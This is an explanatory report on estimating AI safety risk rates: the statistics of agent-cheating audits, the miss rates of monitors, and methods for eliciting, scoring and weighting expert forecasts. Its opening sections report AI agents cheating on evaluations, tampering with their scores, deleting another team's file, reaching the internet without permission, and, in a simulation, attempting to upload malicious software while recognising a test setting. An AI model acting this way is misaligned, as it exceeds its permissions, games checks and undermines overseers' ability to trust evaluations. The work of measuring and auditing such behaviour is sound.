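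According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario ran five times, but the total number of runs is unclear because a scenario may have several variants. The published cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The total is probably not 125 (five runs of each scenario), because no whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 4.1%. If the interval is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

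Five runs of one scenario share the same task, the same files and the same temptation. An agent that cheats in one will probably cheat in the others. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose 25 scenarios are run five times each and no run shows cheating. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the cheating rate would be 3/125, or 2.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 125 runs are equivalent to about 42 independent runs, and the bound rises to 7%. If all five runs of each scenario had the same result, only the 25 scenarios would count, and the bound would be roughly 12%.

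Repeating the same scenarios more times would not help much. An agent that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A thousand runs of each scenario would confirm that rate without showing what the agent would do in a twenty-sixth. Anthropic notes the same problem in its incident analysis, where extra samples from the same moments in a session would barely improve precision because they are highly correlated.

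The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for any of this to explain. But Gray Swan also lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, which is too close to Astra's 0.8% to show that Astra cheats less.

The rate doesn't measure severity either. Faisal describes an agent that freed up space by deleting a file another team was still using. A run like that and a run in which the agent tampered with its own score would both count as cheating.

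### What "we found nothing worse" depends on

An audit can count only the behaviour its methods can detect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 logs of models attempting security challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts made without an instruction not to cheat. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful attempts in another study. The models and denominators differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who read only the earlier audits would have thought cheating was rare.

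Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one. An AI agent looked for evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and this produced about 141,000 transcripts and three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

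How reassuring this is depends on the miss rate. If a search detects each incident independently with probability $r$, it will miss all of $k$ incidents with probability $(1-r)^k$. A search that catches half of all incidents has a 12.5% chance of missing three out of three. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). All four also came from exercises built by the same partner and involved the same kind of mistaken internet access, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, whereas the original failure occurred because a whole group of transcripts never entered the search.

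Assessors can estimate the miss rate by running the search on cases they already know about. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked its automated monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and presents its results as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, used a model to search for cheating and had people confirm each successful case that CAISI reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the model missed.

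Known cases are easier to obtain if researchers plant them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains tasks with loopholes, and software can detect when an agent uses one, so no human or model grader is needed. Meta's HackBench has 169 long agent logs, and researchers inserted cheating into 128 of them. The average log has 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the cheating commands, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A model that missed 35% of the cheating commands and was wrong about 35% of the commands it flagged would score about the same.

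Grading the severity of a behaviour is harder than noticing that a log contains cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating in programming tasks. A miss rate measured on such cases will therefore understate how often the judge misses subtle ones.

If the miss rate is known, the upper bound can account for it by becoming $3/(rn)$, where $r$ is the share of cases the search catches and $n$ is the number of runs. If a search catches 65% of cases and finds none in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1.5% instead of 1%.

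### When a model knows it is being tested

None of these calculations accounts for the differences between a test and real use. Anthropic built a simulated version of its worst incident, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. If the runs are treated as independent, the interval for Mythos 5 is 75% to 87%. That interval applies only to how often Mythos 5 does harm in the simulation, which an automated auditor was actively steering towards harm.

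In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way, so the test may overstate what these models would do to real targets. Claude Haiku 4.5's tests raised the opposite worry, that a model behaves better because it suspects an evaluation. An assessor who sees signs of test awareness often can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

Mythos 5 called the setting fake in 123 of the 150 runs (82%). That leaves at most 27 harmless runs in which it could have believed everything was real, too few to conclude that it is harmless when it thinks the setting is real. With zero harmful runs out of 27, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is about 11%.

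A model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the malicious software, and added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as without the evidence. When a line was added saying outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

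Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use. To turn 82% into a rate for customers, an assessor would need that frequency, and for now would have to estimate it by judgment.

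## Eliciting one assessor's confidence and testing it

Suppose the company asks a safety researcher how often its coding agent will falsely report that tests passed once customers are using it. The rate in the trial was 3%, but customers' projects differ from the trial's, so the researcher has to use judgment. How the company asks can affect the answer, and the answer is more useful if somebody can later compare it with the actual rate.

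### A question that events can settle

The question "Will false test reports be a problem after release?" is too vague for anyone to mark an answer right or wrong. The company could instead ask, "In what percentage of sessions during the first three months after release will the agent report that tests passed when the log shows no test run?" It should also decide in advance how many sessions it will sample and who will grade them.

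Professionals often make forecasts too vague to check. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found that about 20% of a Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts with numbers attached had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was imprecise. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, show how to tighten such wording. In their made-up example, "widespread fighting" becomes a clash between two named groups that kills at least 100 people within a week.

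A precise question can exclude relevant events. For example, a clash that killed 90 people would not count if it fell below the question's death threshold. An assessor may therefore need several narrow questions to cover one broad worry.

### Asking for a range in four steps

People are bad at giving ranges on request. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), the ranges that people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value only about half the time. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tried asking for four things in turn:

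1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident the person is that the range contains the true value

The order is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and then moving too little from it. Asking for each end separately should also bring different evidence to mind. The researcher might think of customers with quick, reliable tests when giving the low end, and of customers with slow, broken ones when giving the high end. Asking for confidence last spares people the difficult task of fitting a range to a confidence level someone else chose.

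Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the method in three small studies of experts in public health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than with a format that set the confidence level in advance. The estimate of this difference was imprecise.

The order of the questions may matter little. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, asked 550 people online to give their best guess either first or last. The order had no significant effect on how wide the ranges were, how confident people felt or how often the ranges contained the truth. Best guesses were slightly better when they came last, missing by an average of about 20 percentage points instead of 22. In all three experiments, 80% ranges contained the truth only 62%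 to 67% of the time. The participants were members of the public, and experts might respond differently. Still, any benefit of the four steps probably comes mostly from asking about the two ends separately and letting people state their own confidence.

One person may be 60% sure of a range and another 90% sure, so the ranges need converting to a common level before anyone compares them. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, describe a case study that used linear extrapolation, for which Mandel and colleagues give the formula:

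$$\text{low} = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{high} = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Here $L$, $U$ and $B$ are the person's lowest, highest and best estimates, $C$ is their stated confidence and $S$ is the confidence level wanted. If the researcher's best estimate is 3% and they are 60% confident in a range of 1% to 8%, the 80% range is about 0.3% to 9.7%.

This rough method stretches the range by a factor of 1.33, but a bell curve would need 1.52, so the result may be too narrow. It also works badly for small probabilities. Suppose the researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, with a range of 0.05% to 0.8% and 60% confidence. The formula then gives an 80% range that starts at exactly zero, which would mean the catastrophe might be impossible. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 0.03% to 1.3%.

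The assessor can give a probability for every level of a severity scale instead of a range, as Saeri and colleagues' experts did. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports better results from this kind of question than from asking for conventional ranges. People who answered it first also considered a broader range of values when they later gave conventional ranges.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

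One answer says little about an assessor's judgment, but a few dozen can say a lot. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that claims given 10% come true about 10% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well an assessor separates the claims that come true from those that don't. The *Brier score* reflects both. It is the average squared gap between each probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

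$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an assessor gives 10% to each of 20 claims, and five come true. Each of those five adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and each of the other 15 adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the average score is $4.2/20 = 0.21$. If the assessor had said 25% every time, the average score would have been 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is the penalty for poor calibration and equals the squared gap between 10% and 25%.

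An assessor who said 25% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to worry about. A more discerning assessor might give 50% to eight of the claims, of which four come true, and 8% to the other twelve, of which one comes true. That assessor would be about as well calibrated and would score 0.146.

An assessor with good judgment can still score badly by chance. If all 20 claims had a 10% chance of coming true and were independent, five or more would come true about 4% of the time. Hemming and colleagues warn that organisers may need many test questions to tell luck from skill.

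The Brier score also rewards honesty, because people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome can reward misreporting. Someone who believes a claim has a 25% chance of being true would minimise the expected distance by saying 0%.

### How well calibrated intelligence analysts are

Mandel and Barnes studied the Canadian unit where Alan Barnes had analysts score their forecasts out of ten. They compared 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts with what happened, as judged by two outside experts. The analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and their probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from the observed frequencies.

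Most of that error was *underconfidence*, meaning the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%. When they said 75%, for example, 90% would have been more accurate. They were more underconfident about harder questions and about those that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that scored 2,013 forecasts, again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success.

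Mandel and Barnes removed most of the error afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme. Their conversion table, which changed 75% to 90% and 10% to zero, cut the typical gap from about 13 points to about 5. They warn other organisations not to copy this without first studying their own forecasts. Using the same table for AI risk would be reckless, because it would change a 10% chance of catastrophe to zero.

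Stastny and Lehner found much worse calibration in another set of intelligence reports, which expressed likelihood in words. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. They compared these probabilities with those from an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on the same events. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. Both sets of forecasts overestimated how often events would happen. Events given a probability of around 70% happened 33% of the time for the reports and 27% of the time for the market.

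Some of the reports' error may come from the readers. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. The distance measure also suits these questions poorly. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event a 0% chance would have scored about 0.18 and beaten both the reports and the market. But the market also beat the reports when Stastny and Lehner used Brier scores, so its advantage doesn't depend on this flaw.

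Training can reduce overconfidence. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to about 1 point. Feedback probably helps too. Mandel and Barnes note that weather forecasters and bridge players are very well calibrated, and both soon find out whether they were right. Doctors may be overconfident, and if a patient recovers, the doctor has little reason to question the original forecast. Safety assessors are in a similar position, because if a company adds safeguards after an alarming rating and nothing goes wrong, the assessor doesn't learn whether the rating was right.

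### Why ranges are too narrow and reports too cautious

People give ranges that are too narrow, while professional analysts hedge too much on yes-or-no questions, because the two tasks are different. To give a good range, people have to imagine values that don't easily come to mind, and any value they don't imagine will probably fall outside it. In a yes-or-no question, both outcomes are already given, so the analyst only has to judge how likely each one is.

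Analysts also have reasons to avoid overconfidence. The Canadians had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and Mandel and Barnes suspect that this made them cautious. By contrast, the political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock knew that their forecasts would be analysed anonymously, and they were overconfident. The Canadians' accuracy is another part of the explanation, because it is difficult to be overconfident when you are usually right, as an article on the findings in Policy Options points out.

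An AI assessor who writes "2%, and almost certainly between 1% and 3%" may have raised the 2% out of caution and also given much too narrow a range. Correcting one mistake would not correct the other, so an organisation should score its assessors' probabilities and ranges separately.

### The record on AI

Forecasters have done worse on AI than the Canadian analysts did on politics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected progress to be too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would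 solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result had not yet been formally validated.

Todd's own forecasts had the same fault. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the stated range. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd attributes much of this to being unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and so forecasting about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

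Todd's examples are not a random sample, and some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were fairly close. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying for safety assessors because Cybench tests cybersecurity skills.

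In an older tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

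The institute later ran a panel on biological risk for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

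The experts' 0.3% was therefore out of date almost as soon as they gave it. Their conditional estimate of 1.5% might still be sound, because they could have misjudged when AI would gain the ability but still be right about what would follow. Anyone who had recorded only the 0.3% would not know how to update it.

Experts have also overestimated AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 to see whether language models helped novices with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results. The median predictions were that 27% of novices with access to the models and 12% of those with only the internet would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not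 statistically significant. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median prediction of 40% for the group with AI.

One trial can't establish a pattern, but the two biology studies suggest that experts can underestimate how well AI will do on a test and overestimate how much it will help people in practice. If so, assessors need separate records of how accurate their forecasts are for capabilities and for harms, because raising every AI-related number wouldn't correct both errors.

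### Why a stated 0.1% is so hard to test

Almost all these scores come from questions that were resolved within a few years. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be tested that quickly. Suppose one assessor puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is, so it hardly helps you tell which one is right. If you initially thought both equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe would raise your confidence in the first assessor only from 50% to about 52%.

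Telling the two apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way would take more than 600 independent cases. Showing that the risk is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no catastrophe. An evaluator would need about 10,000 cases to measure a true rate of 0.1% to within roughly a factor of two. At one case a year, even the first test would take more than 600 years, and AI systems and safeguards would not stay the same for that long.

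Brier scores barely help to test small probabilities of a catastrophe. In any year without one, the best score goes to whoever said 0%. If the catastrophe happened, an assessor who had said 0.1% would score 0.998 for that year and one who had said 1% would score 0.980 (lower is better), although the second had thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which penalises assessors according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, would separate the two much more clearly, but only after a catastrophe or a great many years without one.

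The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a milder version of this problem. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A safety assessor who used such a rule would score very well until the event they are supposed to worry about happened.

Data on lesser harms could help, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say that data on harm linked to AI is scarce, which makes risk estimates hard to validate. They do see a way to catch large errors. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the yearly totals don't change, somebody should review the model. This works for harms that happen often enough to count, which excludes most catastrophes.

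### Substitutes for a catastrophe

*Near-term results* are the obvious substitute. An assessor who estimates the chance of a catastrophe can also forecast next quarter's incident reports, the next model's score on a cyber benchmark or the outcome of a laboratory trial. Hemming and colleagues advise that such test questions should draw on the same knowledge as the main question and use the same format. They should be neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to reason about, and they should preferably concern the future. (Organisers who combine several experts can also use the scores to decide how much weight each one gets.)

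Nobody has shown that skill at these questions carries over to catastrophes. In the institute's tournament, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks was close to zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks much as everyone else did, so picking the most accurate people wouldn't settle the dispute, though they may still be better at judging long-run risks. Parry and colleagues found something similar when the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and the median among those who had best predicted the laboratory trial was 0.18%. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

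Forecasting skill may not even carry over from politics to AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. On ordinary questions, though, a team of ten AI systems came so close to ten professional forecasters that the difference could easily have been chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A company could ask such a system for a second opinion on a severity rating, but should not treat its record on elections as proof that it can judge AI risk.

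Alexander describes one way to get around the lack of repeated cases. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position as often as they like, and comparing a forecast with the spread of outcomes is then possible. In principle, replays could show whether a forecaster who says 0.1% means something different from one who says 1%. A game is much simpler than the real world, though, so a good score would be only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict real catastrophes.

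Predicting replications is a better test of how an assessor reads evidence. Before a second team repeats the company's trial, the researcher could give an 80% range for the rate of false test reports that the team will find. The result might arrive within weeks, and the company could collect dozens of these forecasts in a year. But two teams that use the same unrealistic tasks can get the same misleading result, so a researcher could predict replications very well and still be wrong about what customers experience.

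*Later expert verdicts* can cover questions that no measurement will settle, such as whether an incident deserved to be called "severe". The assessor could forecast whether a panel of outside reviewers will uphold the rating a year later, after seeing more evidence. Anthropic's change of mind about its three security incidents between July and September 2026 shows that a later verdict can differ from the first. But a panel can be wrong too, and an assessor scored against its opinion has an incentive to predict what the panel will think rather than what is true. After Parry and colleagues' respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. They may have learned something, but agreement alone doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate.

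An assessor with a good record on these substitutes has earned some trust on similar questions. If the researcher's 80% ranges for replications have contained the result 41 times out of 50, the company can report that record beside the researcher's next such range. If it reports the same record beside a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it should add that nobody has tested the researcher on probabilities that small.

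## Combining several assessors and weighting them by tested performance

Suppose the company asks three researchers how likely it is that its coding agent will cause a severe outage at a customer's business in the first year after release. They answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The company could have them talk until they agree, combine their answers with a formula, or publish all three. If it uses a formula, it also has to decide whether to give more weight to researchers who have done better on test questions.

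### From discussion to private estimates

The simplest method is to have the researchers discuss the rating until they reach a consensus. They can share evidence and correct each other's mistakes, but a senior or very confident person may sway the rest. They may also agree on the wording but not on its meaning, as Sherman Kent's board did with "serious possibility".

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately over several rounds. After each round, the organisers share everyone's estimates and reasons, usually without names, and the experts can revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran their severity survey this way. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the organisers hope the experts will move towards consensus, and can combine the estimates with a formula if they don't.

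The *IDEA protocol* is a modified Delphi method that ends with a formula whether or not the experts agree. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone and gives a range, using the four-step question from the previous section.
2. *Discuss.* The experts compare their estimates and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second, final set of estimates.
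4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the final estimates.

The discussion can reveal why people disagree. The researcher who said 20% may have been counting any outage longer than an hour, while the one who said 0.1% was counting only losses above $1 million. If so, they were answering different questions, and no formula could sensibly combine their answers. Since the final estimates are private, a researcher who still disagrees doesn't have to do so in front of colleagues.

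### Mean, median and average log-odds

The three most common formulas give very different results for the three researchers. The mean and median are familiar. The third formula converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, averages these, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table also shows what happens if one researcher gives a more extreme answer.

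| Formula | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 0.1%, 1%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average log-odds | 1.3% | 0.29% | 1.9% |

The mean is right if you think one of the three researchers has the correct probability and have no idea which. It is also the natural choice for a rating based on expected harm. But it depends almost entirely on the highest answer, and hardly changes if the most optimistic researcher divides their probability by a hundred.

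Averaging the log-odds gives that researcher much more influence. It also has the advantage that if all three researchers learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the mean. But one overconfident optimist can pull the result far down, and an answer of exactly 0% makes the combined probability zero whatever the others think. The median protects against a single extreme answer, high or low, but would ignore a researcher who had good reasons for saying 20%.

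If the company's "very low" category ended at 2%, the mean would put this risk above that category, while the other two formulas would put the risk inside it. The company should therefore choose its formula before it sees the estimates, so that it can't pick the one that gives the rating it wants.

When combining assessors' ranges, it is better to average their whole probability distributions than to average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Many people average the ends, but this can produce a range that nobody believes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original range and overlaps neither. Averaging the distributions would leave most of the probability near the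 two original ranges.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 18 of 33 expert studies, ranges made by averaging the ends of the experts' ranges fitted the true answers so badly that a standard statistical test would reject them as inaccurate. Averaging distributions also improves single best guesses. In a larger set of studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians typically missed the true answer by 1.46 times as much as the median of their averaged distributions.

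### Cooke's classical model

All these formulas treat the three researchers as equally good judges. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead weights experts by how well they answer *seed questions*. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke (2016) sets out the full method in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

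For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true answers should fall in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one.

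Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions.

| | Bottom bin | Lower middle | Upper middle | Top bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

To calculate the *calibration score*, the organisers first measure how far the observed shares $s_i$ are from the expected shares $p_i$ over $N$ questions:

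$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. For expert A, this gives

$$D = 20\left(0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}\right) \approx 1.5$$

For expert B, $D$ is about 27.3. The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of $D$ at least this large by bad luck. With enough questions, $D$ follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives 0.68 for A and about 0.000005 for B. Eight of B's ten 90% ranges missed the true answer, which luck would almost never explain. (No expert can score 1 on ten questions, because nobody can have half an answer in a bin. The best possible score is about 0.83.)

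An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges. If the true answers all fell inside, five on each side of the median, the calibration score would still be about 0.55. The *information score* therefore rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers every expert's answers and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. If $r_i$ is the share of that whole span that lies in bin $i$, the score for one question is

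$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Suppose the span runs from 0% to 100%. A gives 5%, 20% and 60%, and B gives 15%, 20% and 30%. A's information score is 0.44 and B's is 1.48. An expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is the calibration score $C$ multiplied by the information score, provided that $C$ reaches a *cut-off* $\alpha$:

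$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \geq \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

If those were A's and B's average information scores, A's weight would be about 0.30 and B's about 0.000008. B's ranges are more than three times as informative by this measure, but B still gets almost no weight because its calibration is so poor. Colson and Cooke note that information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

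To set the cut-off, the organisers try different values. For each value, they take a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions and score it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The cut-off also encourages experts to state what they believe, because doing so maximises their expected score over many questions.

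Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine experts who estimated the damage done by invasive species in the Great Lakes. Despite their expertise, their calibration scores on 13 seed questions ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The model gave 65% of the weight to one expert, 35% to another and none to the other seven. On the seed questions, this weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. For the quantities the panel was asked to estimate, the two combinations had similar medians, but the ranges with equal weights were 34% wider on average.

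Poor scores are common. Only 87 of the 320 experts in the 33 studies had a calibration score above 0.05. In 15 of the studies, the version of the model with one fixed weight per expert gave all the weight to one expert. This may produce the best score, but a company that describes such a result as its panel's view should make clear that it is one person's estimate.

### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

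Performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, which date from 2006 to March 2015. But this comparison is *in-sample*, meaning that the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights, which unfairly favours performance weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the removed answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least nine of 14 studies about 21% of the time.

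Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, if one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, both have the same weight after equal numbers of heads and tails, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the forecast for heads rises to 68% and the removed tail gets only 32%. Removing a head does the reverse, so performance weighting always does badly on the removed toss.

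The example shows a real bias, since a fresh toss would go against the new weights only half the time. But it also shows how much one observation can change the weights. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, then no significant difference in 40. Cooke compared their first set of figures with the published ones, found large discrepancies, and could not identify six of the 28 studies. Some of the published figures came from old software that handled very small scores poorly, which may explain part of one discrepancy. In the most extensive test, which Colson and Cooke also review, Justin Eggstaff and two co-authors found a significant advantage for performance weights across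 62 studies.

In their own test of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their advantage was smaller than in-sample, though, with the typical ratio of the combined scores (calibration times information) falling from 3.36 to 1.44. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

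Performance weights had a better combined score because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so neither score is bad. But a safety assessor may care more about a range that includes the worst plausible outcome than about a narrow one, and might reasonably prefer equal weights even where their combined score is lower.

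This evidence has other limits. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the tests on the 33 and 49 studies, and those tests also use the model's own scoring system. With ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for testing. Colson and Cooke had no true answers for the questions the 33 panels met to settle, so nobody knows whether the weights improved those estimates.

There is stronger evidence that some experts consistently outperform others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. If good scores were just luck, the gap between the best and worst members should have been as large in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. The real gaps were far too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

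### When equal weights do as well

Performance weights work better when at least one expert is well calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's test, the typical ratio was 1.54 in favour of performance weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 when it was lower. Equal weights did better in seven of the 33 studies. In one, on the effectiveness of surgery, they did better regardless of how many seed questions were used to set the performance weights.

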